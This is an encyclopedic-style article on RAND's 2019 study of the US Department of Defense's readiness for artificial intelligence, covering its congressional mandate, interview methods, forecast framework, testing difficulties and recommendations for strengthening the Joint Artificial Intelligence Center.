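# Justin Grana and RAND's 2019 report on the Pentagon's readiness for artificial intelligence

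## The mandate from Congress, the authors and the method, 2018 to 2019

*The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by Danielle Tarraf, William Shelton and colleagues, is a study of how ready the US Department of Defense was to use artificial intelligence (AI). The RAND Corporation, an American nonprofit research organisation, published it in December 2019, and the economist Justin Grana was one of its 24 authors. "Posture" is defence jargon for readiness, which here meant how well the Pentagon could build or buy AI, test it, put it into use and maintain it at scale. The team concluded that, despite some positive signs, this posture was "significantly challenged" on all six dimensions they examined.

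### What Congress ordered

The Pentagon's 2018 National Defense Strategy put long-term competition with China and Russia first, while interest in AI as a disruptive technology was rising in Washington. On 27 June 2018 Patrick Shanahan, then deputy secretary of defense, announced the creation of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) in a memorandum. (An appendix to the RAND report dates the memorandum to July.) The department's AI strategy, whose public summary came out in February 2019, made the JAIC its focal point. The new centre was to speed up the delivery of AI tools, coordinate the department's existing AI work, and "scale" AI, which means moving from demonstrations, pilots and isolated uses to deployment everywhere it could help.

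By 2018, DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, had funded AI research for more than fifty years. That September it announced a further $2 billion for new and existing programmes. But the Pentagon had never put the results to use on the scale of the whole department.

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2019, the annual law on defence policy, took effect on 13 August 2018. In section 238, Congress required the Secretary of Defense to coordinate the department's AI efforts and to make one senior official responsible for them. Under subsection (e), that official had a year to complete a study of AI and report to the congressional defence committees. The official had to consult experts from the department, other agencies, universities and business. The study had to include a "comprehensive and national-level review" of advances in AI that mattered to the armed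 forces, and of the department's competitiveness in AI. Congress also wanted near-term recommendations on how to organise for AI, recruit and keep skilled people, and get the most from research spending. It asked as well for proposals on data standards, the sharing of training data, relations with other agencies and new legislation.

### How the question narrowed

In December 2018 Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the director of the JAIC (not the Shanahan who had signed the memorandum), asked RAND's National Defense Research Institute for an independent assessment "in the spirit of" Section 238(e). The institute is a federally funded research centre whose sponsors include the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the Joint Staff. The phrase was apt because the law assigned the study to the designated senior official, and Shanahan received that designation only later in the project, by October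 2019.

Work began on 21 December. On 11 January 2019 the study's principal investigator and other RAND staff met the congressional staffers who had drafted the section, to find out what they meant by it. The meeting changed the study a good deal. The staffers wanted it to examine whether the department was well positioned to build and buy AI, not to rank the Pentagon against its rivals, although Tarraf and colleagues acknowledge that the word "competitiveness" seems to suggest a ranking. The JAIC gave the same guidance. The staffers already had plenty of surveys of AI techniques and their possible military uses and did not want another, though they thought some "myth busting" might be in order. They asked for a framework that others could reuse for other technologies, and they stressed that the assessment should be independent.

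The report does not assess whether the United States was ahead of China or behind it, and anyone who cites it on that point is misreading it. Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues (2021) state in a short summary for policymakers, *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, that such comparisons lay outside their mandate. By contrast, the Pentagon's own 2018 posture reviews, on nuclear weapons and on cyber operations, had both dealt at length with threats and near-peer competitors. The Navy's Cybersecurity Readiness Review of March 2019 is more like the RAND report because it also examined the institution itself and relied on interviews, but it followed a specific loss of data and covered a narrower subject.

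The study also excluded ethics. In July 2018 the department had asked the Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outside advisers, to draw up principles for the ethical use of AI, and the JAIC told RAND to leave the subject to the board. The board approved its proposed principles on 31 October 2019, less than four weeks before Congress's deadline for RAND's report. That deadline was originally 13 August, exactly a year after the act became law, but it moved to 26 November after the department asked for more time. The team estimated that this left nine months of effective work.

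The team also chose not to define "artificial intelligence." Section 238 defined the term for its own purposes but also required the Secretary of Defense to write another definition, so RAND asked about a broad range of technologies.

Tarraf and colleagues made a more consequential choice by listing among their assumptions that AI is a transformational technology and that the Pentagon should therefore look for ways to spread it widely, rather than adopt a few separate tools. They took this premise from the language of Section 238 and a recommendation of the Defense Innovation Board. This is normal for a commissioned study, but it means the report only identifies the obstacles the department faces if it wants AI everywhere, and offers no independent evidence that it should want this.

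### Justin Grana's part

Grana is listed sixth among the authors, after Tarraf, Shelton, Edward Parker, Brien Alkire and Diana Gehlhaus Carew. The authors don't attribute chapters to individuals, so the judgments are the team's, and it would be a mistake to quote them as Grana's personal views. The team describe their technical expertise as including control theory, machine learning, optimisation, game theory, software engineering and quantum physics, but they don't say who specialises in which field.

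Grana's subject is game theory. In a curriculum vitae from July 2019, when the interviews for the study were under way, Grana (2019) writes that he has been an associate economist at RAND since 2018 and teaches game theory at its graduate school. He received his doctorate in economics from American University in 2016, for work on using game theory to detect cyber attacks, and was a postdoctoral researcher at the Santa Fe Institute from 2015 to 2017. He lists two journal articles. One presents a statistical test for detecting an intruder already inside a computer network. The other applies deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards, to problems where several agents must make decisions whenever certain events occur. The second is the closer of the two to AI, but neither is about the economics of AI in the usual sense of its effects on jobs, growth or markets.

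His other RAND work from the period applies game theory to conflict. *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, draft of November 2019) models an attacker and a defender in cyberspace. The defender can signal that it is able to retaliate but cannot be sure who attacked it. In some equilibria, a noisy signal deters the attacker. In another, which the three researchers call "somewhat counter-intuitive", the defender gains by sending signals that bring on more attacks. The journal version, *Cyber deterrence with imperfect attribution and unverifiable signaling*, appeared in 2023. *Findings on Mosaic Warfare from a Colonel Blotto Game* (Grana, Lamb and O'Donoughue, 2021) studies a contest in which two sides divide their forces among several battlefields. One side has a "Mosaic" force of many small units, and the other must commit its strength in large blocks. The Mosaic side could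 exploit the other's inflexibility, but its advantage shrank as the forces grew, unless there were several kinds of capability and the battlefields responded to them differently.

All of this is mathematical modelling of adversaries. The 2019 report is mostly about strategy documents, budgets, hiring and data inside the Pentagon, and it has little visible connection to Grana's other publications.

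### Six dimensions

To turn a vague question about readiness into something they could investigate, the team split it into six dimensions under three themes.

| Theme | Dimension | What the team looked at |
|---|---|---|
| Executive view | Organisation | Vision, strategy and committed resources; structures; who holds which role and authority |
| Execution | Advancement | Research, development and prototypes; testing and verification, the work of showing that a system meets its purpose and performs safely |
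| Execution | Adoption | Buying, fielding and maintaining systems; changing doctrine and procedures to make good use of them |
| Enablers | Innovation | Internal culture; ways of bringing in outside ideas and outside people |
| Enablers | Data | Data as a resource; rules for collecting and using it; storage and computing |
| Enablers | Talent | The skills the department needs; recruitment, retention and careers |

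The congressional staffers had asked for dimensions that would apply to almost any technology, and five of the six do. Only the data dimension is specific to AI.

The team then did four kinds of work at roughly the same time: interviews in government, interviews in universities and industry, historical case studies, and a review of spending. They filled gaps with their own expertise and with published literature, which they consulted "opportunistically" as the study went on.

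### The interviews

The study relied mainly on interviews. The team held 102, all but 11 of them in person. Of these, 68 were in government, including 59 in the Department of Defense, and 34 were outside government, with 25 in industry and nine in universities. Tarraf and colleagues mention no separate programme of site visits, so the evidence consists of what people told them about AI in the department rather than their own observations of systems in use.

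To prepare for the interviews, the team wrote four to eight broad questions for each dimension and used them to build generic interview guides for different kinds of people, such as acquisition officials, laboratory researchers and potential users. A member of RAND's survey group checked the guides to weed out yes-or-no questions. A typical interview lasted about an hour and focused on one or two dimensions, with at least two RAND staff present, one of them taking notes. Interviewers could drop the guide if the conversation went somewhere useful. They wanted the interviews to complement one another and build a broad picture. They therefore deliberately did not ask everyone the same fixed questions, which means the answers cannot be treated as a poll.

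They also made no recordings, hoping people would speak more frankly, and promised not to name or quote anyone or attribute any remark to a person or an organisation. The report lists only the organisations.

On the military side, the list includes DARPA, the JAIC itself, the main offices under the Secretary of Defense, and headquarters staffs and research laboratories in the services (the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps). The team tried to speak to people of similar rank and role in each service, which was hard because the Navy and Marines organise themselves differently from the other two. Of the combatant commands, which direct military operations, only Transportation Command is included. The sample therefore leans towards people who fund, develop and manage technology rather than those who would depend on it in combat.

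The team approached six of the highest-ranked university departments in computing and electrical engineering, and added Cornell Tech because it combines technology and business teaching. At two of the universities, the request ended up with senior administrators who had no technical background. The 25 industry interviews covered 16 organisations, including five technology firms (Amazon, IBM, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palantir), four defence contractors and two consultancies. The team also chose three investment banks because their uses of AI seemed to parallel the Pentagon's, which range from office work through support for military tasks to combat. It chose two hospitals because hospitals, like the Pentagon, have long used a mix of computer systems from different contractors, and because some had begun to put AI researchers and doctors in the same centres. The sample did not include Google,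 Facebook or OpenAI. The team concedes that it wanted a broader industry sample but could not secure the interviews, and that access and availability may have biased the sample.

They left out the national laboratories, other federally funded research centres and research centres attached to universities. They also left out the intelligence agencies, except that the list of interviewees' organisations includes the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for those agencies.

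In the main text, the government interviews run from 3 April to 29 August 2019, but Appendix A dates the first one to 27 February. The authors do not explain the difference. The end date, which is the same in both places, matters more for readers because the findings describe the department as its people saw it no later than that summer. The team started the outside interviews later, running them from 15 May to 3 September, so that they would know what to ask.

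### Case studies and the closed annex

The six case studies covered the Pentagon's history with AI, its history of software development, its preparation for cyber operations, the "offset strategy" (the Cold War effort to make up for Soviet numbers with better technology), the spread of unmanned aircraft, and Big Safari, an Air Force programme that adapts aircraft quickly for special missions. The team polled RAND colleagues for candidates, then picked six that it could finish in time and that together touched on every dimension. Researchers were told to seek critical as well as friendly sources, and colleagues reviewed early drafts.

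The authors did not compare the cases with one another. A proper comparison would have required starting with a theory and selecting cases to test it, and they had done neither. Each history therefore suggests what has helped or hindered the Pentagon before, but it cannot show that the same factor would have the same effect on AI.

The spending review was the only quantitative part of the study. The Pentagon's cost-assessment office supplied raw programme-level data from its budget exercises for 2019 and 2020, and the team used it to judge how much the department was committing to AI, over what period and in what balance. The review's methods, findings and recommendations are all in an annex that is not public. The team kept the review largely separate from the rest of the analysis, so the published conclusions do not depend heavily on it, but outside readers cannot compare officials' stated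 priorities with their spending.

### From notes to findings

The interviews produced several hundred pages of notes. The team sorted them with Dedoose, a program for attaching labels, or codes, to passages of text. The codes formed a tree, whose top level held the six dimensions, a branch for what interviewees understood by AI and a branch for remarks about Congress. The next level held the large questions from the interview guides. Finer codes below that separated what the Pentagon was doing from what other organisations did and from what interviewees thought the Pentagon should do.

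The main interviewer first sorted passages into the top-level branches. The lead researcher for each dimension then applied the finer codes to every passage on that dimension in all the interviews. Finally, the leads wrote memos on themes they had noticed, including any that did not fit the tree. Tarraf and colleagues remark that they did not have to worry about intercoder reliability, the degree to which two people label the same notes in the same way, because only one person used the detailed codes for a given dimension. But this also meant there was no way to measure how far the labels depended on who was reading.

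The authors say they then used their own judgment at several points. They always treated recurring themes as important but sometimes included rarer ones. They also decided whether common opinions were correct. Many interviewees, for instance, confused verifying AI with verifying ordinary software, and the team relied on its own technical knowledge to set that view aside. Officials often agreed about the obstacles but disagreed about the remedies, sometimes within the same office, so the recommendations depend more on the authors' judgment than the diagnosis does.

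The summary of the government interviews seldom includes a count. It uses "some" for a theme that came up in several interviews and "one" for a single opinion that the team found interesting. The authors print the full code tree, so readers can see how the team sorted its evidence. But the notes are private and most of the counts are missing, so readers cannot tell how many people supported a typical finding.

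## What the report said AI could do for the Pentagon, and by when

To judge how ready the Pentagon was for AI, the team first had to work out what AI could do for it in 2019, and how soon. Their interviews help explain why they did not define the term "AI".

In 75 of their interviews, Tarraf and colleagues asked what AI meant. Some people described it by its techniques and others by its aims, and several said they avoided the term. When the team asked 21 of the interviewees whether the Pentagon would benefit from a single definition, 11 said yes, six said no and four were undecided.

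The team found problems with each of the usual ways to define AI. A definition by aspiration, such as "machines that think", is easy to write and feeds the hype, but doesn't help an official decide which budget lines count as AI. A definition by technique soon goes out of date. Expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, dominated the field in the 1980s, but by 2019 most of the excitement was about deep learning. A definition by capability, such as recognising objects in photographs, has a similar problem because nobody is good at predicting what the technology will do next. The Pentagon still had to count its AI spending and its AI specialists. The team thought it needed a working agreement for each purpose, and doubted that one definition could serve both. This is sensible, but it makes their forecast harder to score, since people can disagree about which systems count.

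### Four factors and three categories

The team proposed a framework rather than a definition of AI. Its three parts were the technologies, the range of military applications, and investment over time. The team wanted decision-makers to consider these together because the application affects which techniques will work, and both affect how long investments take to produce results.

The RAND team thought the biggest recent gains had come from supervised deep learning, in which a neural network with many layers learns patterns from examples that people have labelled, then looks for them in new data. Training the network takes a lot of data and computing power, but using it afterwards takes much less. The team pointed to progress in recognising images and speech, and in translating and sorting documents. They did not list programs that write text or computer code among the advances. They were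 warier of deep reinforcement learning, the technique in one of Grana's papers. Programs trained with it had beaten champions at Go and the computer game StarCraft II, but the training was inefficient, the results were hard to reproduce, and the technique's value outside games and simulations was uncertain.

The team placed each application on a spectrum using four factors:

- how far the user controls the environment in which the system is built and used
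- how much data, computing power and communication bandwidth will be available
- the tempo, from hours or days down to real time
- what a failure would cost, and whether anyone could recover from it.

Two tasks that look alike to a user can be far apart on this spectrum. In 2019, AI could feasibly recognise cats in pictures from the web, at a desk in the Pentagon and with a ready-made set of labelled images, but it might not have been able to recognise missile launchers in satellite images in real time on a battlefield.

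Enterprise AI, the team's term for office and management systems, is at the easy end. These systems, such as those for finance, personnel and health records, typically operate inside the United States in a controlled setting, with ample resources and a relaxed pace, and people can usually repair the damage from a mistake. Operational AI is at the hard end. It has to work in changing conditions against an enemy, often with little data, bandwidth or time and with serious consequences for failure. Examples are the Patriot air-defence missile system, the Navy's Aegis combat system and Skyborg, an Air Force prototype then in development.

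Mission-support AI lies in between. It includes software for planning logistics and Project Maven, which used machine learning to help analysts review large amounts of drone video. Maven shares features with the categories at both ends, since drones collected the footage in the war zone but the processing took place in the United States.

Tarraf and colleagues admit that the boundaries are fuzzy, and they draw the categories as overlapping circles. They call the four factors independent but explain in a footnote that the factors tend to vary together in practice. Otherwise, a single line from easy to hard would make little sense. Their 2021 summary uses health records as an example of a setting where the consequences of failure "might be negligible". This seems to understate the risk, because a wrong entry about an allergy can hurt a patient.

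### The forecast

The team divided the future into five-year windows, a practice they took from their industry interviews. As a rule of thumb, they estimated when each category could be deployed at scale if the Pentagon invested adequately in all three from 2019. Enterprise AI would take up to five years (by about the end of 2024), most mission-support AI five to ten years (about 2025 to 2029), and most operational AI more than ten years (after 2029).

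These are dates for use across the department, and the authors expected some individual systems to arrive sooner, even in combat. They suggested electronic warfare, the contest over radio and radar signals, because it is largely digital, and uses where a flawed system might be better than none. They wanted careful investment in operational AI to start at once, with realistic expectations about when it would produce results. Patriot and Aegis had been in service for decades, so "more than ten years" can only refer to new systems that use the recent advances in learning from data.

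The forecast depended on adequate investment, and the team wanted money not only for the applications themselves but also for data, computing, user training, testing, and basic research with no product in view. On basic research, they recalled that most machine-learning researchers had abandoned neural networks in the late 1990s. A group that a Canadian research institute had brought together revived interest in them around 2006. But the team never said how much investment would be adequate, which makes the forecast difficult to prove wrong. If the systems haven't arrived by the forecast date, one can always answer that the Pentagon spent too little.

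The government interviews support the order in which the report expects the categories to arrive. In 15 of them, people with technical backgrounds put enterprise AI nearest to deployment and operational AI furthest away. In three, they saw early gains in all three categories, and thought surveillance, intelligence analysis and predicting when equipment will need repair were among the most promising uses outside the office. Nobody expected operational AI to reach scale before enterprise AI. The interviews give much weaker support for the number of years, which is the team's own estimate.

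Two interviewees felt that senior military leaders wanted them to work only on operational AI. Another thought combat systems might face less red tape, because the bureaucracy accepts changes to warfighting more readily than changes to business processes. None of the researchers the team interviewed at the services' laboratories worked on enterprise AI, and some remarked that companies already sold it.

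That commercial supply was the main reason for optimism about enterprise AI, but the team didn't think the technology would spread easily. The department would have to learn to collect, clean and share its data, which they called "a monumental endeavor". They also doubted that the promise of savings would persuade many offices to adopt it, since an office that spends less than its budget may lose the difference.

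### Why military uses would take longer

Deep learning needs examples that people have labelled. In *Department Of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structures, Investments, And Applications* (Porter, 2018), Lisa Porter, then the Pentagon's deputy under secretary for research and engineering, told a House subcommittee that recent progress in recognising objects in images came largely from a two-year labelling campaign. More than 50,000 workers in 167 countries produced about 15 million labelled images. Algorithms trained on them did well with similar pictures but poorly with satellite images. There may be few suitable battlefield examples to label, and Tarraf and colleagues thought it remained to be seen whether artificial data could make up for the shortage.

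Porter's satellite example also shows what the team meant by calling deep-learning models "artisanal". Engineers often built a model by hand for one application, and it did not readily carry over to another. Transfer learning, which applies what a model learned on one task to another, might eventually help, but in 2019 the team still considered it a research topic.

The models were also brittle. An adversary can alter an input, sometimes very slightly, so that a network misreads it. All eight interviewees asked about such attacks considered them a serious problem with no clear technical solution, and some predicted an endless "cat-and-mouse game" between attack and defence. One was less worried about precise attacks than about those that confuse a system so that neither the operator nor the attacker can predict what it will do.

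Another difficulty was that companies had designed most of these tools for their own purposes. Commercial classifiers need retraining as the data change, and their designers usually assume a connection to the cloud, which forces in the field may not have. Companies may also aim for a different kind of accuracy, which Porter explained with two measures. Precision is the share of a program's flags that are correct, and recall is the share of the real targets that it finds. Someone searching the web for cats wants high precision and won't mind if the program misses many cats, but someone searching for missile launchers needs high recall.

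Suppose a set of satellite images contains 100 real launchers, and an engineer can run the same program at two settings. The numbers are invented.

| Setting | Objects flagged | Correct flags | Precision | Recall | Launchers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60 | 57 | 95% | 57% | 43 |
| Loose | 400 | 95 | 24% | 95% | 5 |

An analyst with enough time to check every flag may well prefer the loose setting, although three-quarters of its flags are wrong. It requires 340 more checks and finds 38 more launchers, or about nine checks for each one, and a missed launcher may fire. If a weapon acted on the flags directly, 305 false alarms could be a disaster. This mismatch looks like the easiest obstacle to remove, because an engineer can often trade precision for recall just by lowering the score at which the program flags an object.

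### Testing and verification

Tarraf and colleagues were bluntest about testing, judging the available methods "nowhere close" to ensuring that AI would perform well and safely, particularly in safety-critical systems. Designers need verification and validation to trust their own designs. Managers need testing and evaluation to see whether a system meets its requirements, and users need them to decide whether to rely on it.

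Even for conventional control systems, engineers had only partial ways to check that a system would behave safely. They could try to prove it mathematically, but such proofs seldom scaled to large systems. They could run extensive simulations instead, but it was hard to justify confidence in the results theoretically, since a thousand safe runs don't guarantee that the next will be safe. Both methods also left out parts of the real world, which might include the cause of an accident.

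Machine learning adds to the difficulty because a model's behaviour depends on its training data, so someone has to check the data as well as the model. The authors concede that it was not yet clear what checking a data set would involve. Two interviewees added that engineers must repeat the tests whenever they retrain a model. All of this applies to systems that learn only before deployment. The team set aside systems that keep learning during use, which it placed in "the distant future".

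Several people in industry suggested a practical alternative: monitoring a system while it runs and stepping in if something goes wrong. The team pointed out that this only works if someone can spot the trouble early enough, the damage in the meantime is manageable, and the system can go offline. A bank can suspend a faulty trading program, but a ship under attack would be worse off if it switched off its missile defences.

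Interviewees raised the lack of reliable testing in 16 of the government interviews and gave it as a major reason why operational AI was not ready. Five of the seven technical interviewees in universities raised it too. One government interviewee guessed that the big technology companies had better methods and kept them private, but the industry interviewees who discussed testing also described it as a serious open problem. Only one person argued that the Pentagon should take more risks with AI whose safety nobody could guarantee.

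### The Strategic Computing Program

The team's caution about dates also came from the Pentagon's history with AI. In the 1970s, DARPA funded a speech-understanding programme. When the researchers demonstrated their three systems in 1976, they and the agency could not agree on whether the work had succeeded, because nobody had fully specified the test at the start. According to Tarraf and colleagues, such disappointments led to research funding cuts that lasted for years.

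DARPA tried again in 1983, on a much larger scale. *Strategic Computing* (1983), the plan for the new programme, estimated a cost of about $600 million over the first five years. It chose three military applications: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for combat pilots and a system to help manage a naval battle. The planners tied the research to a timetable of demonstrations, so that the applications would "pull" the technology along. They imagined a reconnaissance vehicle that could cross up to 50 kilometres of country and travel at up to 60 kilometres an hour. They estimated that its vision system needed 10 to 100 billion instructions per second, at least 250 times the 30 to 40 million that the most powerful conventional computers of the day managed.

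Tarraf and colleagues credit the programme with increasing funding for AI research and the number of specialists, but they describe its technical goals as far too ambitious. They conclude that the Pentagon should not try to force progress by setting schedules for putting immature technology into use. They also observe that even experts had been bad at predicting which tasks would be hard. Machine translation, for example, had once looked like a straightforward programming job.

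The results were more mixed than this short account suggests. The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* gives a fuller history. The pilot's assistant never reached an ordinary cockpit. In a 1988 demonstration it took 180 minutes to do the computing for a 30-minute flight, which was no worse than planned. Later work showed that it could not do some tasks, such as recognising certain manoeuvres, and in 1991 two of the Air Force officers in charge wrote that the field lacked techniques for verifying such systems. The land vehicle was one of the programme's biggest disappointments, at least in the short term.

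The naval system worked. Its developers set up a test version near the Pacific Fleet's operational headquarters at Pearl Harbor, gave it the same data the headquarters received, and had experienced officers try it. By 1987 it had cut some planning tasks from 15 hours to as little as 90 minutes, according to the Good Science Project. A version for individual ships also impressed the Navy, although at first it could not run in real time.

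All three projects had a timetable, so scheduling alone cannot explain why two of them failed. RAND's four factors explain it somewhat better. The system at Pearl Harbor ran in a room on shore, with good data and officers who were used to spending hours on a plan, which makes it mission-support AI in RAND's terms. Of the two that failed, one had to work in a cockpit and the other in open country.

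## The verdict of December 2019 and the eleven recommendations

The RAND team found serious obstacles in the Pentagon on every dimension of their framework. They made eleven recommendations. Four are "strategic" (S-1 to S-4), meaning they need a major effort or institutional change. The other seven are "tactical" (T-1 to T-7), more limited steps that mostly support the strategic ones.

| Dimension | Main findings | Recommendations |
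|---|---|---|
| Organisation | No baselines or metrics; a central office too weak for its task; service AI bodies with unclear roles | S-1: match authority and resources to the mission of scaling AI. T-1: a five-year road map for the JAIC. T-2: one for each service's central AI body. T-3: regular reviews of all AI investments. T-4: a regular technical workshop |
| Advancement and adoption | No reliable way to test AI; little contact between those who build it and those who use it | S-2: advance testing together with industry and academia. T-5: a testing budget in every AI project. T-6: links between researchers, developers and operators |
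| Innovation and data | Slow contracting; data missing, closed, incompatible or unexplained | S-3: treat data as a critical resource. T-7: open some data sets to outside researchers |
| Talent | No job classification, tracking or clear career path for AI workers | S-4: permeability and openness |

### The JAIC's goals, powers and staff

The Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy described using AI to "transform all functions of the Department" but set no baselines (measured starting points) or metrics for judging progress. Tarraf and colleagues wanted both, partly to find out whether the department was making progress and partly to give its leaders a reason to keep funding AI. Two of their industry interviewees had said that a company can't claim AI has made a process faster or cheaper unless it knows how the process performed before. The Army and the Air Force had published their own AI plans, also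 without metrics. The Army's plan concentrated on combat, and the Air Force's on data and infrastructure.

The JAIC's powers did not match its task. Under its founding memorandum, Pentagon organisations had to coordinate with it on any AI initiative worth more than $15 million a year. Smaller projects stayed with the services and agencies, according to Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018). Even above the threshold, the JAIC could neither direct spending nor stop a programme that did not fit the strategy. It could compile a list of projects, but the list was doubtful because the department had no agreed rule for what counted as an AI project, and its budgets did not show AI that formed a small part of a larger system. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon AI Efforts Disorganized* (2019) gives $15 million as the report's only public figure for AI spending,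 but this seems to be the threshold rather than a total.

The report is more careful about money than some of the publicity around it. Tarraf told a reporter that the JAIC lacked the "authorities or resources it needs", according to FedScoop's *Pentagon lacks tools, support to scale AI, says RAND report*. The same article puts the centre's initial funding at $93 million and the department's request for fiscal 2020 at $268 million. In the report, the team say they have no basis for judging whether the amount was adequate. They worried about how long the funding would last, and could not establish whether the JAIC could submit its own requests to the department's five-year budget plan.

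The JAIC's staff was also unsettled. The first employees were mostly officers on loan from the services for six months, and at the time of the interviews the JAIC expected 70 percent of its personnel to turn over. The next group of officers would stay for a year. The JAIC had also secured 75 posts for fiscal 2020, 59 of them civilian. Many people applied for policy jobs, but few applied for technical ones.

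Many interviewees did not know what the JAIC was for. Some thought it should be an agency with wide powers and others a small centre that set standards, and people in the same organisation sometimes disagreed. Tarraf and colleagues suspected that better publicity would not fix the confusion, because the department had not decided what it wanted the JAIC to be. One person in industry saw a contradiction in calling the JAIC the face of military AI while giving it no authority over budgets, since money is a source of power in the Pentagon. Interviewees were keenest on the JAIC's plan for a common platform of data, tools and standards, and they had long wish lists for it. They were less enthusiastic about its showcase projects, which included predicting when equipment would need repair and helping with disaster relief.

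The services had central AI bodies too, but the team could not work out how much authority most of them had. A brigadier general headed the Army's, while a captain who was about to move on co-led the Air Force's. The team took the choice of such a junior officer as a sign that the Air Force was not making a significant effort to centralise.

### Two options for stronger central direction

S-1 has two options. The first would give the JAIC authority over the services' AI budgets and workforce, which would probably require Congress to act. Under the second, which would work within existing law, the JAIC's director would chair a council with one AI leader from each service, and each service would create or strengthen a central body to coordinate and invest in AI. Under either option, the director would appear at least once a year before the Deputy's Management Action Group, where senior civilian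 and military leaders advise the deputy secretary on resources and other matters.

That annual appearance matters most under the second option. Suppose the Army and the Air Force were each paying for nearly the same repair-prediction tool. The JAIC's director could move the money under the first option, but under the second would have to raise the duplication in the council and, if neither service gave way, ask the deputy secretary to settle it. How well the council worked might therefore depend on how much the deputy secretary cared about AI.

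The team also described a more modest fallback, in which the JAIC would set policy and standards and spread good practice. They thought these functions were probably necessary but unlikely to bring rapid progress by themselves.

Whatever its powers, the JAIC needed a more precise goal than "scaling AI". In recommendation T-1, the team suggested that the JAIC's first five-year road map concentrate on enterprise AI, which they expected to mature first, and lay the groundwork for other kinds. They admitted that enterprise AI was less exciting than combat AI but thought it more likely to succeed. Yearly goals would provide early results and keep the showcase projects from becoming what industry interviewees called "pet projects", which are hard to expand and serve no larger plan. In T-2, the team recommended that the services' central bodies produce similar road maps.

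Under T-3, the JAIC would review AI investments across the department once or twice a year, together with the under secretaries for research and acquisition, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the services. The workshop in T-4 would bring together the technical leaders of AI projects to share results, including lessons from failures. The JAIC could already organise a workshop or write a road map with its existing powers, but a review that found waste would achieve little unless someone had the power to act on it.

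### Is centralisation the right answer?

The argument for a strong centre rests largely on the industry interviews. In companies that had transformed themselves with AI, leaders had ordered the change and had typically set up a core team and committed money for years. One interviewee said that centralising at the start had been key to success and that decentralising too early would probably have done harm. The team cite this single remark in both their findings and their recommendations. They also cite research on organisational change that supports the need for backing from top leaders, though this differs from central control of budgets.

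This is thin evidence for such a large reform. The team did not systematically compare centralised companies with decentralised ones. Some of the organisations it interviewed had AI capabilities scattered across their divisions before they created a central team, so in those cases the central team may have been a way of organising progress they had already made.

The Pentagon also differs from most companies in that, as the team concede, the services' history and independence make it more like a large conglomerate than a single large firm. Congress had recently given the services more control over buying. Its reform, which took effect in February 2018, split up the office of the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics and returned much of that office's buying authority to them. The first option would mean asking Congress to reverse part of that decision for the sake of one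 technology.

In the team's government interviews, researchers were generally open to more formal coordination between their laboratories. But they warned that it would help only if the laboratories saw a benefit, and would fail if leaders simply imposed it or centralised decisions about research. The recommendations do not address this warning.

The history of the Cold War offset strategy offers only limited support for centralisation. The stealth fighter and GPS satellites succeeded without much cooperation between services. Assault Breaker, a plan to stop Soviet tanks with precision weapons, needed the Army and the Air Force to work together, and it languished without a clear owner. A stronger central office might have forced them to cooperate, but the programme also depended on immature technology, and the team doubted that organising it differently would have saved it.

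The evidence supports the common platform and shared standards, which people in the department were asking for, better than it supports giving the JAIC control of the services' budgets. The team thought that if the JAIC succeeded, AI would spread through the department and the centre could eventually close, though probably not for ten years or more.

### Did the sponsor get what it paid for?

The JAIC's director commissioned the study, which recommended a stronger JAIC. Breaking Defense called this unsurprising and added that RAND, though highly respected, was "not known for challenging the fundamental premises" of the Pentagon's questions. The suspicion is reasonable, since five of the eleven recommendations (S-1, S-2, T-1, T-3 and T-4) give the JAIC more authority or a leading role. The team also assumed that the JAIC was the focal point for AI and would remain so for several years, so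 they were unlikely to recommend abolishing it.

On the other hand, they criticized their sponsor, the JAIC. They called its mission too vague to plan around and questioned whether anyone had a clear idea of its purpose. They also suggested that its performance might need a review after the first five-year plan. Some of this criticism is weak evidence of independence, because it often blames the department for giving the JAIC too little, a complaint the JAIC would have welcomed. The second option is better evidence, since it would leave the services in control of their own money.

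The report also had an outside reviewer, Frank Kendall. According to *Frank Kendall*, the U.S. Air Force's official biography, he was under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics from 2012 to 2017 and sat on the board of the contractor Leidos from 2017 to 2021. He therefore knew the Pentagon's buying system from having worked inside it, and he did not work for the JAIC. But he had also run the central office that Congress went on to break up, so he was unlikely to be sceptical of central power. The authors thank him for his feedback without describing it, and accept sole responsibility for the conclusions. His involvement offers some reassurance about the quality of the work but can't settle whether it was biased.

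The objection applies mainly to the recommendations about organisation. The JAIC had much less to gain from the findings on data or hiring.

### Testing, adoption and the trouble with start-ups

Because existing testing methods were inadequate, S-2 would have the JAIC coordinate a joint effort with industry and universities to improve them. DARPA and the services' laboratories would work on the underlying science, the JAIC would turn the best available practice into guidelines, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, would develop national standards. The team would have liked the theory to come first, but the department was already deploying AI and needed practical rules in the meantime.

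T-5 would require every funded AI project to include a budget for testing. The team call this a "forcing function" because it would make developers think about testing from the start. It is one of the most practical proposals in the report because it would cost little to adopt and be easy to check. But its value depends partly on the success of S-2, since a testing budget can't be spent on methods that don't exist yet.

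The team at first treated developing AI and adopting it as separate dimensions, then combined them because the two stages overlap. Engineers build a model, put it into use, learn from the results and retrain it, perhaps every few days or even hours. The Pentagon's traditional buying process assumed that development, purchase and maintenance followed one another, as they more or less do for a ship. One interviewee said that even "rapid" acquisition could take two years, and another suggested treating AI like perishable goods. The department had recently introduced a faster route for buying software, but the team thought it was too early to tell whether that route would suit AI.

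Researchers in different parts of the department mostly learned of one another's work through personal acquaintances, and developers had little or no regular contact with the people who would use their systems. Some users feared for their jobs or did not trust the technology. The team thought the distrust was justified, given the state of testing.

T-6 would create or strengthen links between researchers, developers and operators. For enterprise AI, the team suggested focus groups of users in fields such as finance and health care. For the other categories, each service might set up an experimental unit to try out new technology, from whiteboard sketches to late prototypes, and work out how to use it. An airborne radar system from the offset strategy shows why planning for use matters. It drew criticism for its performance in Bosnia, which government auditors blamed on the Pentagon buying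 it without a suitable plan for using it.

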